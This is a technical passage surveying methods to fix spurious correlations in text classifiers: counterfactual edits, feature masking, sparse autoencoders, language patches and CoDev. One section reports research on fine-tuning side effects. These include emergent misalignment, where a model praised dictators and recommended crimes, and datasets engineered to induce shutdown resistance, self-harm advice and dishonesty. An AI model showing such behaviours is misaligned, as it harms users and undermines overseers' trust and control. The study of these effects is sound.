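The older model trained on original reviews did no better than chance on the revised ones. It had learned associations with words such as "horror" and "romantic", which describe a film's genre and stay in place when an editor reverses the opinion. Suppose "horror" appears in 100 original reviews, 30 positive and 70 negative. The revised versions add 70 positive and 30 negative reviews containing the word. In the combined set, "horror" appears 100 times with each label, so it no longer predicts either, and nobody had to identify the spurious correlation to remove it.

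Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only slightly. With training sets of equal size, BERT lost 1.7 points on original reviews, or about eight reviews out of 488. It lost nothing when the revised reviews were added to 19,000 originals.

High accuracy on revised reviews is less convincing than high accuracy on texts that no editor touched, because the same group of editors produced the training and test revisions. A BERT classifier could tell revised from original reviews 77.3% of the time, so the revisions contain recognisable patterns. On unedited texts, training BERT on the half-and-half set instead of 3,400 original reviews raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Kaushik and colleagues made 15 such comparisons with five types of model, and the edited data gave higher accuracy in 14 of them.

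### What the edits leave alone

Balancing the counts, which removes "horror" as a cue, can also remove a word that is a good reason for a label. Suppose "gripping" appears in 80 positive and 20 negative reviews, and the editors reverse each review's label by changing other words, perhaps adding that the story was supposed to be gripping. The word again appears in 100 reviews of each class, and a classifier that counts words learns to ignore it.

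Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse this problem in a linear model. Each text has some features that are real reasons for its label and others that are spurious, and the two groups are equally informative in the original data. The edits change only some of the real reasons, which account for a share q of the group's total strength (measured by the squared length of its average feature vector). Joshi and He prove that training on the edited data gives a larger error than training on the original data alone if

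q < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77

The error here is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of an ideal model that uses all the real reasons and no spurious ones, measured on texts where the spurious features are no longer associated with the class. The threshold depends on the assumption of equal strength, so it should not be applied to real reviews. It does show that edits covering more than half of the real reasons can still do net harm.

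They tested the prediction with RoBERTa on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three classes as MNLI. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and the edited sets used a single kind of edit. The table gives percentage accuracy on pairs made with three kinds of edit.

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
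| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on inserted words improved accuracy on that kind of edit by 4 points but reduced accuracy on negation by 14. Training on replacements of whole phrases, a broader kind of edit, did less harm. With the number of examples held at 1,400, adding more kinds of edit steadily improved accuracy on MNLI.

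Variety matters more as ordinary data become plentiful. Above about 2,000 examples, training on unedited pairs gave better results on MNLI than training on the same number of pairs with edited ones included. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found that adding edited pairs had no advantage over adding a similar amount of ordinary data. Editors often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "not", which made the spurious correlation between negation and contradiction even stronger than in the original data. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

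None of these experiments used sentiment data, where Kaushik and colleagues had found clear gains on text from other sources. A plausible reason for the difference is that a film review contains many opinions an editor can change, while an SNLI sentence may need only one new word. Kaushik's editors used at least eight recognisable kinds of edit. No experiment here tested whether film-review edits of a single kind would do the same damage.

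### How often an edit should change the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues approached edited data from a stricter starting point. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in a test of language understanding, no single word should reveal the label, because a competent reader knows that even "amazing" can appear in a negative review. Any word that occurs more often with one label is then an artefact of how people collected the texts. To detect one, take the share p̂ of texts with the word that are positive, and the number n of those texts, and compute

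z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

If 55% of the reviews containing a word are positive, then z = 2 when the word appears in 400 reviews and z = 10 when it appears in 10,000. Large datasets therefore contain many small but statistically significant biases, and collecting more texts in the same way does not remove them.

Editing can remove them, but only at the right rate. Suppose a share p of the original texts with a certain word are positive. If editors leave that word in place and their changes reverse the label with probability s, the positive share in the edited texts is

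p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

With p = 0.7, edits that never reverse the label leave the share at 0.7, and edits that always reverse it change the share to 0.3, an equal bias in the other direction. The share becomes 0.5 only if half of the edits reverse the label (s = 0.5). Gardner and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for edits to the word itself, under independence assumptions they describe as unrealistic for human editors. They treat the result as a guideline that about half of the edits should change the label.

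Two sets of edited texts from an earlier project fit the guideline. The first set consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. For the median word, the label changed in 43% of cases, and most of the significant biases disappeared. The second set consists of IMDB reviews in which every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews appeared as biased as the originals.

That is consistent with the gains from edited film reviews, because Kaushik and colleagues trained on the originals and the revisions together. In the pooled set, each review appears once with each label, so the words the editors left unchanged occur equally often with both labels. The revisions alone lack this balance, and a support vector machine trained only on them scored just 58.3% on original reviews.

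Whether balancing "amazing" is an improvement depends on what the classifier is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants to label real film reviews correctly. Losing an informative word in the way Joshi and He describe is a drawback for that purpose, but it is intended in a test of whether a model understands how words combine.

### Narrow fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

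Fine-tuning on a narrow set can still cause interference in newer encoders. *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data* (2025) trained ModernBERT, a recent encoder, to recognise questions with the same meaning. After six passes through a set of Quora questions, precision rose by 22% on Quora but fell by 8% on medical questions. With gentler training on the same data, precision on medical questions rose by 4% instead. The damage was therefore avoidable, but a developer who measured only Quora precision would have had no reason to train more gently.

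A large language model can also learn a shortcut from a small sentiment dataset. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to grade restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, with each review tagged with the topics it mentioned. They filtered the training set to link ambiance with high grades, much as in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. On test reviews where ambiance was linked with low grades instead, the model did much worse than one trained without the shortcut.

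The remedy changes only the training prompts, not the reviews or grades. Each training prompt tells the model to give higher grades to reviews that mention ambiance, and this instruction is removed at test time. The best version of the instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. This may be because the instruction already accounts for the pattern, so the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and instructions about an unrelated topic, such as shoe size, worked much worse. The method therefore depends on someone having noticed the shortcut.

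Developers often fine-tune a model that has uses besides classification, which can make the side effects harder to foresee. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the best-known case. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a language model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this effect disappeared. A model thus learns from an example's context as well as its content. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) interprets such effects as spurious correlations, in which a curated dataset carries incidental properties along with the task. On this view, the insecure code and the ambiance reviews illustrate the same problem.

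The effects are uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on questions before fine-tuning to partly predict which ones it would answer badly afterwards. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that the effects also depend on earlier training, since training on documents can link two behaviours so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other.

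Reading training examples is a poor way to anticipate side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to produce 6,575 fine-tuning datasets of about 150 examples each. The datasets resemble ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in other areas. The eight target behaviours include recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read examples from 64 of the datasets correctly identified a behaviour that the data would induce, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model.

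Ye and colleagues searched for harmful datasets, so their count does not show how often an ordinary correction has such effects. But they also cite an unintended case in which a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest after its release. If a company corrects a general-purpose model's sentiment labels and also uses the model to answer customers, it would need to test both uses, because neither the added reviews nor the sentiment scores would show a change in the answers.

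## Showing and editing what the whole classifier has learned

Adding training texts changes a classifier's learned associations without showing anyone what they are. Some researchers instead summarise what the classifier does across thousands of texts, ask people which associations make sense, and switch off the rest. The summary can reveal faults that nobody would find by examining a handful of errors. But the edits affect every text, and the people who choose them see only what the summary includes.

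### Averaging a word's effects

The simplest summary averages each word's attributions over the texts that contain it. Liu, Guo and Mahmud (2021), in *When and Why does a Model Fail?*, did this for a convolutional network with positive, negative and neutral classes. They deleted word j from each of the N training texts that contain it and averaged the size of the change in the probability of each class k:

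I(j, k) = (1/N) Σᵢ | P(k | text i without j) − P(k | text i) |

They then linked the word to the class with the largest average change. Crowdworkers took an hour to review the 2,000 words with the largest effects outside the neutral class. Five workers saw each word. At least three of them agreed on 1,725 of the words, and they rejected the linked class for 161 of those. The network had learned to treat the restaurant chain names "panera" and "wingstop" as positive, and "netflix" and "kashmir" as negative.

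An average hides how a word's effect depends on its neighbours. In the toy model, deleting "good" lowers the score of "good" by 2 and raises the score of "not good" by 1. The average size of these changes is 1.5, which doesn't show that they go in opposite directions. A signed average would be zero if "not good" were twice as common as "good", as though the word had no effect. Ignoring the signs can also link a word to the class it counts against. If deleting a word raises the probability of the positive class by 0.4 and lowers the other two by 0.2 each, the formula links the word to the positive class, even though the word makes that class less likely.

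A faulty association also causes errors in only some of the texts where it appears. The network wrongly labelled "Panera gives me diarrhea" positive, and LIME gave "panera" an attribution of 0.576 and "gives" 0.046, against −0.159 for "diarrhea". In "Panera is good", which the network correctly labelled positive, "panera" got 0.153 and "good" 0.152. Liu and colleagues therefore used the global list to interpret local explanations, calculating for each prediction what share of the attribution towards the predicted class came from words that people had rejected. The share is 0.93 for the first sentence and 0.50 for the second.

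Of the predictions for test tweets with a share above 0.4, 85.9% were wrong, compared with 67.7% for any share above zero. The second figure is only about 14 points above the network's 54% error rate on all test tweets. The score was still a better warning sign than the network's confidence. Of the 100 predictions the score ranked as most suspicious, 82 were wrong, compared with 71 of the 100 with the lowest confidence.

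For rare words, the result depends on which texts are averaged. Suppose "subtitles" occurs in 1% of reviews and deleting it changes the prediction for half of those. Deleting it then changes 50% of predictions among reviews with the word but only 0.5% among all reviews. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, point out that averaging over all texts can undervalue features that are rare but decisive when they occur. A developer needs both rates, because the first measures how strong the association is and the second measures how much it matters overall.

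### Grouping texts by their important words

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, kept each text's attributions together. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and took 2,500 reviews that it had labelled negative. They found the five tokens with the largest gradients in each review, then automatically grouped reviews whose important tokens were similar. In one group, containing 5% of the reviews, the leading tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". The reviewers had written ratings such as "4 / 10", and BERT was using them to predict the label.

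At least 12% of IMDB reviews contain such a rating. A rating is good evidence of a reviewer's opinion, so the correlation isn't strictly spurious, but it lets the classifier get many reviews right without handling the rest of the text. Of the reviews in the group, 98% contained a rating, but the group included only half of all reviews with ratings, mostly because the digits in the others weren't among the most important tokens. Three grouping methods that didn't use attributions produced no group in which more than 16% of reviews contained a rating.

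Ebert and colleagues also tested whether words with high attributions affected the classifier's predictions as the attributions suggested. They trained BERT to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia, averaged the attributions over toxic comments and took the ten highest words. Inserting one of these words into a harmless comment raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.41 on average. Words chosen for their statistical association with the toxic label raised it by 0.31, and words from a standard list of identity terms raised it by only 0.06. Individual terms on that list could still have a large effect. The classifier gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a toxicity probability of 0.85.

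Unlike ExSum, the grouping doesn't require anyone to name the relevant kinds of words in advance, but someone still has to work out what the texts in a group have in common. The grouping doesn't repair anything, and it ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "not good, just long" from "good, just not long".

### Tracing a network's features to phrases

FIND, the system by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, summarises a network's internal features and lets people switch them off. Their convolutional network has 30 filters, each of which scans the text for phrases of two, three or four words. The feature vector f contains the strongest response of each filter.

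For every training text, a program traces each feature back to words using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the feature's value and works backwards through the network, dividing the value R_k of each unit k among its inputs according to what they contributed:

R_{j←k} = (z_jk / Σ_j′ z_j′k) × R_k

Here z_jk is the contribution of input j to unit k. In this network, the result is the phrase that produced the filter's strongest response. The program collects these phrases from the whole training set and prints them as a word cloud, with larger type for stronger responses. One feature's cloud includes "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

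Ten crowdworkers look at each cloud and choose the class it suggests, or say that it could be either. The program compares the majority's choice with the class that the feature supports in the classification layer. If they differ, it disables the feature with a mask:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Q is a table with the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies each entry of W by the matching entry of Q. All entries of Q start at 1, which leaves W unchanged. Setting column i of Q to 0 removes feature i from the score of every class. The developers then retrain W and b on the original training data, keeping the filters and Q fixed.

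The earlier film review, with features (2, 1, 0.5), scored 1.2 for the positive class and 0 for the negative. Masking the first feature lowers the positive score by 1.6 and raises the negative score by 1.0. The scores become −0.4 and 1.0, and the probability of the positive class falls from 0.77 to 0.20. Retraining may restore the right label by giving more weight to the other two features. Masking one feature and retraining can therefore change how the classifier uses every feature that people decided to keep.

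### What happened when people disabled features

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first tested whether people could use the word clouds to tell good features from bad ones. They trained sentiment networks on only 500 Yelp reviews, so that some features would be poor, and ranked the features by the workers' ratings. Macro-F1 was 0.732 with all 30 features. It fell to 0.676 without the ten best-rated features and rose to 0.743 without the ten worst, though the rise is small compared with the variation between training runs. On a task with four product categories, disabling the ten worst-rated features lowered macro-F1 slightly, from 0.829 to 0.821, so even those features held some useful information.

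The table shows the results of disabling features based on the workers' votes. All figures are averages over three networks. A lower gender gap (explained below) is better.

| Training data and classes | Tested on | Features disabled, of 30 | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing reviews, positive or negative | Clothing reviews | 6 | Macro-F1 | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews, positive or negative | Music reviews | 6 | Macro-F1 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
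| 20Newsgroups, Christianity or atheism | Newsgroup posts | 14.3 | Macro-F1 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| 20Newsgroups, Christianity or atheism | Web pages on religion | 14.3 | Macro-F1 | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Biographies, surgeon or nurse | Biographies | 11.3 | Gender gap | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Tweets, abusive or not | Tweets | 12 | Gender gap | 0.232 | 0.303 |

One of the six features disabled in the clothing networks responded to "my ... year old", as in "my 3 year old son loves this". The phrase accompanies praise for children's clothes but doesn't indicate the quality of a song or a restaurant. Average macro-F1 also rose on a mixture of other products and on Yelp restaurant reviews. These gains are small because, according to Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, most of the features were already relevant to sentiment.

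Many of the newsgroup networks' clues for atheism were the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider. Disabling those features worsened predictions on posts from the same collection, where the names are still useful clues, but improved them on web pages, where they aren't. As with Ribeiro's word deletions on the same data, a developer who tested only on held-out posts would have rejected the change. The edited networks were compared only with the unedited ones, so the results don't show how much of the gain on web pages would have come from disabling features at random.

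The gender gap measures whether the classifier makes a certain mistake more often for one gender:

gap = | FPR − FPR_male | + | FPR − FPR_female |

FPR is the false positive rate, which in the biographies is the share of surgeons the network labels as nurses. FPR_male and FPR_female are the same rate for texts containing words such as "he" and "she", respectively. The workers' votes reduced the gap between these rates by about a third and cut the corresponding gap for nurses labelled as surgeons from 0.338 to 0.149. Macro-F1 fell only from 0.950 to 0.934.

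In abuse detection, where a false positive is a harmless tweet that the network labels abusive, the workers' votes widened the gap. The workers had kept features that respond to phrases such as "these girls are terrible". This was reasonable because the phrase is abusive, but such features also link words for women to abuse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues don't explain why the gap grew. One possible cause is that the retrained layer gave more weight to these mixed features after 12 others were disabled. When a single annotator disabled all 18 features that involved gendered words, the gap fell to 0.205, but macro-F1 dropped from 0.783 to 0.743.

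FIND was a response to the warning by Wu and colleagues about local decisions. The workers judged features of the whole model, never single predictions, but their edits still had an effect that nobody had predicted from the word clouds. The researchers found it because they measured the gap separately. Macro-F1 under the workers' votes fell by just over a point, to 0.770, which would not have caused concern.

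### Where word clouds stop working

As the abuse features show, one feature can respond to several patterns, some useful and some harmful, and the mask can only keep or remove them together. A cloud also contains only phrases from the training texts, so it can't show how a filter would respond to a phrase like "never dull" if no training text contained it.

Larger networks require more human judgements. BERT-base has 768 features before its last layer, so ten judgements per feature would mean 7,680 for one classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest instead disabling attention heads, the units that combine information from different words, because there are fewer heads than features.

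The word clouds also worked poorly on recurrent networks, whose features depend on a whole sequence of words. In the Yelp test, disabling the ten best-rated features lowered macro-F1 only from 0.799 to 0.798, while disabling the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. The workers' ratings therefore didn't match what the network relied on. Even disabling 20 of the 30 features lowered macro-F1 by less than four points, which suggests that the features duplicated one another.

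Subtle faults are harder to correct this way than obvious ones. In their later survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni observe that FIND worked better on gender bias than on the shift from clothing reviews to other products.

### Why "problems" counts as praise

People can misjudge even an accurate summary. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, tested this with words like "problems", whose learned association looks wrong but is useful. They trained a logistic regression classifier, a simple model with one weight per word, for each of five Amazon product categories, and looked for words with large weights that people would find surprising. Another such word is "fit", which supports the negative class for car products because buyers seldom mention fit unless something doesn't fit.

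The 300 participants each saw four such words. They judged which class a word supported, whether the classifier should treat it as strong evidence, and in what situations reviewers might use it. The researchers had chosen only words whose removal significantly lowered the classifier's performance, so the right answer to the second question was always yes. When they saw only the word, participants named the right class 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Only 25% of their answers both named the right class and accepted the word as evidence.

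Five other groups saw different kinds of help:

| Help shown | Right class more often | Accepted the word more often | Listed more valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive and negative reviews with the word | yes | yes | no |
| 25 positive and 25 negative reviews | no | yes | yes |
| Typical phrases for each class | yes | no | yes |
| Share and reviews | yes | yes | no |
| Share and phrases | yes | yes | yes |

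The shares alone are a pure global explanation. People who saw only the shares were persuaded to accept the association but weren't helped to say why it holds, and they didn't find the shares more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no help. The phrases showed why the association holds. For "problems", they included "without any problems" on the positive side and "problems since" on the negative.

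This matters for systems like FIND, where a worker who sees a word cloud full of "problems" beside a positive weight could reasonably disable the feature, which would make the classifier worse. The same word can also support different classes in different settings. "Minutes" supports the positive class for car products, which people install in minutes, and the negative class for pet products, which break within minutes. Qu and colleagues studied only single words in linear models, and their participants didn't edit anything, so it remains untested whether adding phrases would lead to better edits of a neural network.

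### Splitting features with sparse autoencoders

Recent work tackles features that mix several patterns by splitting them up. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the internal numbers of another one. It turns a list of numbers h from the classifier into a much longer list z, and then reconstructs the original from z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h, while the function σ allows only a few entries of z to be non-zero. The entries of z are the autoencoder's features. Ideally, each feature then responds to a single pattern that people can recognise.

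Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to a BERT classifier that sorts AG News items by topic. Their autoencoder turns the 768 numbers that BERT produces for each token into 6,144 features, of which 8 are active at a time. Some features respond to recognisable topics, such as sports statistics, hostages or Nintendo consoles.

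Splitting makes the features clearer but leaves eight times as many to inspect, so the SAEfarer tool ranks them by the classifier's errors. A user might ask for features that are active mostly in technology stories misclassified as business. For each feature, the tool calculates what percentage of the texts that activate it contain this error, then lists the features with the highest percentages first.

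Five doctoral students who research interpretability each spent half an hour using the tool on the news classifier. They found the rankings useful but couldn't make sense of some features. They also wanted to read whole articles, because a snippet often didn't show whether the classifier or the label was wrong. Strong responses can also give a misleading impression of a feature. One feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle and more weakly to someone who "shuttled" between places, yet the ranking counts both as activations. Kerrigan and colleagues caution that the rankings show correlation, so a feature active in many errors need not have caused them.

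### Do the new features affect predictions?

Le Bail and colleagues tested directly whether features affect predictions by setting a feature to zero and counting how many predictions changed among the texts that had activated it. They developed ClassifSAE, which analyses one list of numbers per text, taken from near the end of the network. During training, a small extra classifier learns to reproduce the original model's labels from a subset of the features, which concentrates the relevant information in that subset. A penalty discourages any feature from being active in more than a tenth of the texts.

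They compared it with a plain sparse autoencoder and with HI-Concept, an earlier method that trains features so that removing them changes the classifier's predictions. Each method extracted 20 features. The table gives averages over four datasets: AG News, IMDB, tweets labelled for sentiment, and tweets labelled for offensive language.

| Classifier and method | Predictions kept after reconstruction (%) | Predictions changed by removing a feature (%) | Texts that activate a feature (%) | Similarity of those texts |
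|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain autoencoder | 97.4 | 2.0 | 20.4 | 0.31 |
| BERT, ClassifSAE | 97.7 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 0.45 |
| BERT, HI-Concept | 99.3 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain autoencoder | 88.9 | 16.0 | 41.9 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ClassifSAE | 96.4 | 17.6 | 10.1 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HI-Concept | 98.3 | 7.3 | 61.3 | 0.10 |

The last column shows how similar in meaning the texts that activate the same feature are, as measured by a separate language model. Zero is the average similarity of two texts in the dataset, and higher values suggest a clearer theme. On BERT, the features with the strongest effect on predictions had the least clear themes, which is a problem for anyone who wants to edit them. ClassifSAE's features have clearer themes but somewhat less effect on predictions.

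On IMDB film reviews, ClassifSAE's features did not always have the most similar texts, although Le Bail and colleagues state that they did for every classifier and dataset. With BERT, the unadjusted similarity was 0.305 for ClassifSAE and 0.310 for the plain autoencoder, and every method they tried scored close to 0.30. The reviews average 234 words and touch on many subjects, so this measure may be unable to detect a theme in them. Removing one ClassifSAE feature changed 2% to 22% of the predictions concerned on IMDB, depending on the classifier, and 10% to 20% on tweet sentiment.

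Le Bail and colleagues connect one error with a global feature. A classifier labelled a report of Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball as world news. Three features were active, two of them associated with sport. The third, associated with world events, responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the mark of a news agency whose stories are often about world events. Word attributions alone would also have pointed to "AFP", but the feature shows that the classifier groups the mark with world events in other articles too. Le Bail and colleagues didn't test whether removing the feature would correct more errors than it caused.

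Simpler tools sometimes find the same faults. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a feature that helped distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's responded to full stops. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An ordinary logistic regression classifier, run on 2.8 million tokens of other text, also responded most to punctuation, so it would have revealed the same fault. Classifiers built on sparse features also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text than those built on the original numbers, according to *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026).

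### Switching off sparse features

FIND's mask has a close successor in SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects sparse features and sets the unwanted ones to zero. *SAEBench* (2025) turns this into an automatic test. Its data include the same kind of biographies that FIND used, arranged so that gender predicts profession. The test trains a classifier for profession on them, removes features related to gender, and measures accuracy on data where the two are unrelated:

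score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the best possible is 90%, the score is 0.5. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a change to how autoencoders learn raised this score on a small language model, Pythia 160M, at every level of sparsity tested. A high score means removing gender left the classifier able to recognise professions. The score doesn't measure the kind of damage seen in FIND's abuse detector, where overall accuracy held up but one group of people fared worse.

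*Less is Enough* (2026) automates the judging with a language model, which uses the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly to classify it as relevant or irrelevant to detecting toxic requests. The model accepted a feature that responds to questions about robbery and burglary and rejected one that responds to the word "According". Automation makes it practical to review thousands of features. However, these two examples are easy cases, and a judge that relies on the meaning of the passages could reject a feature that responds to "problems", as Qu's participants did.

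## Corrections with a stated scope, and tests of what they change

A developer can limit a correction to particular texts by stating which texts it is for and having the system check that condition before applying it. Disabling a feature in FIND or training on new examples does not set such a limit. This check may be wrong, so developers also need ways to measure which predictions changed.

### Patches in plain language

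In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) let developers correct a classifier by writing a patch, a sentence of the form "If condition c, then consequence q". One sentiment patch is "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". It should apply to a review that calls the tacos "the bomb", but not to a sentence about the authorities finding a bomb in a restaurant.

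One part of the model, the gate, estimates the probability g(x, c) that the condition holds for text x. Another part, the interpreter, reads the text together with the consequence and produces new class probabilities I(x, q). The system then mixes these with the original classifier's probabilities f(x):

Fix(x) = g(x, c) × I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] × f(x)

Suppose the original classifier gives the tacos review a 0.30 probability of being positive, the interpreter gives it 0.95, and the gate gives the interpreter's prediction a weight of 0.90. The combined probability is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885, so the label becomes positive. If the gate gives the interpreter a weight of only 0.02 for the sentence about the authorities, the original prediction hardly changes.

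An override patch specifies the label directly, as in "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative", and needs no interpreter. When there are several patches, the system uses only the one with the highest gate probability.

Adding a patch changes no weights, so it can affect other texts only through the gate. But the gate and interpreter need to be trained once. Murty and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a language model from 2019, on SST-2, then trained both parts on sentences built from templates. In many of these sentences, they replaced the key adjective with an invented word such as "wug", whose meaning varied between examples, so the interpreter had to read the patch to find out what the word meant. On tests that required information from the patch, accuracy was 70.6% with these invented words in the training data and 55.6% without them.

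The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two rows cover parts of the Yelp data where the classifier did comparatively badly. The search rules apply the same corrections by matching strings of text.

| Texts | Original classifier | After patch training, no patches | Search rules | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews that mention stars | 93.1 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| Yelp reviews with slang such as "bomb" | 89.1 | 88.6 | 91.9 | 93.2 |
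| The slang words in their ordinary sense | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.1 | 100.0 |
| Clothing reviews | 89.6 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 90.1 |

Two patches raised accuracy by 1.4 points on reviews that mention stars, and a handful raised it by 4.1 points on the slang. The gain on clothing reviews was only half a point. The researchers wrote the patches after reading only 10 to 20 of the classifier's errors. A search rule for star ratings fails on "Will deduct 1 star for the service but otherwise everything was excellent" because it can't distinguish a deduction from a rating.

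To test scope more directly, they labelled 500 Yelp reviews separately for food and service, and wrote patches that required the overall label to follow one of the two. On reviews where food and service differed, the classifier gave the required label 79.6% of the time, up from 52.1%. Where a patch's condition didn't hold, 99.4% of predictions stayed the same.

The researchers also fine-tuned the original classifier on up to 128 labelled examples from each set of texts. Fine-tuning needed more than 100 examples to match the patches on the reviews that mention stars, but only 16 on the slang. As the number of slang examples grew, however, accuracy on the same words in their ordinary sense fell substantially, apparently because the classifier had learned to treat "bomb" as praise wherever it occurs. The comparison may understate how well fine-tuning can work, because the researchers describe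 training on the new examples alone, and mixing in original data prevented much of the damage in the experiments with behavioural test suites.

### When the gate gets the scope wrong

Murty and colleagues found that the gate was much less reliable on a second task, deciding whether a text describes two people as married. They wrote seven patches, such as "If p₁ and p₂ have a daughter, then label is positive" and "If p₂ is the daughter of p₁, then label is negative". Together the patches raised F1 from 65.5 to 72.9. After patch training, the model scored 61.4 with no patches. Four of the seven patches, each used alone, lowered that score, the worst to 49.4.

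The gate often gave high probabilities to conditions that didn't hold, but it tended to rank the patches correctly. Suppose a text mentions a couple's daughter, and the gate gives 0.9 to "have a daughter" and 0.7 to "is the daughter of". If the developer has written only the second patch, the system applies it and wrongly pushes the prediction towards "not married". If the developer has written both, the system uses the first.

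The researchers then checked by hand the texts whose predictions the seven patches had changed. The chosen patch's condition held in only 42.9% of them. Even when the new label was correct, the condition held in only 72.3% of cases. A developer who saw only the rise in F1 would have concluded that the patches were working as written.

Corrections can still interfere with one another even though no weights change. The system applies the patch with the highest gate probability, so a new patch can take over texts that an earlier one handled correctly. The system also can't combine patches, so it could not use "caviar is a kind of food" together with a patch about food. Each added patch makes classification slower.

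### A local model for each concept

Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, present CoDev, a system that corrects a classifier by changing its weights and helps the developer find where the correction goes too far. Users specify concepts, each of which pairs a kind of text with the behaviour the user wants. One concept is that religion does not imply sentiment. A user who adds neutral sentences about religion may teach the classifier that every text with a religious word is neutral, which would make it misjudge "I love Islam".

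CoDev trains a local model for each concept and a global model for everything:

1. The user supplies a few labelled examples. CoDev trains the local model on these alone, and the global model on the original data and all earlier concepts.
2. CoDev gives some of the examples to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which writes similar sentences. It favours examples on which the local and global models disagree.
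3. The user discards generated sentences that fall outside the concept and labels the rest.
4. CoDev updates both models, now training the global one on the new concept's examples as well, and repeats the process from step 2 until a round produces no new labels.

The local model can learn quickly because it handles only a narrow range of texts. When the two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so the user's label corrects an error. Both may also give the same wrong answer, so CoDev sometimes picks sentences on which they agree, though less often as the local model improves.

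In a pilot study with four users, one began with sentences about Islam that the global model already labelled correctly. In the first round, the global model still mislabelled "Alice practices Islam daily" as negative, and the local model mislabelled "Alice is a radical Islamist" as neutral. After several rounds, the remaining disagreements were over sentences that the users could no longer decide how to label.

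### How combining two examples creates a disagreement

Khani and Ribeiro explain interference with a linear model that has three features and the score θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃. With fewer examples than features, many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. In texts that belong to the concept, the first two features are always equal.

| Training examples | Weights | Score of (0, 0, 1) |
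|---|---|---|
| Concept: (1, 1, 0) should score 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Original data: (0, 1, 1) should score 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Both | (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) | 2/3 |
| Both, and (0, 0, 1) should score 0 | (0, 2, 0) | 0 |

The local model learns from the first row and the global model from the third. The global model fits both examples perfectly, so the problem can't be detected from its training error. But the original example contains the third feature, and the smallest weights that fit both examples put some weight on that feature. The third feature is absent from the local model's training data, so the local model gives it a weight of 0. The two models therefore disagree about (0, 0, 1), which belongs to the concept because its first two features are both 0.

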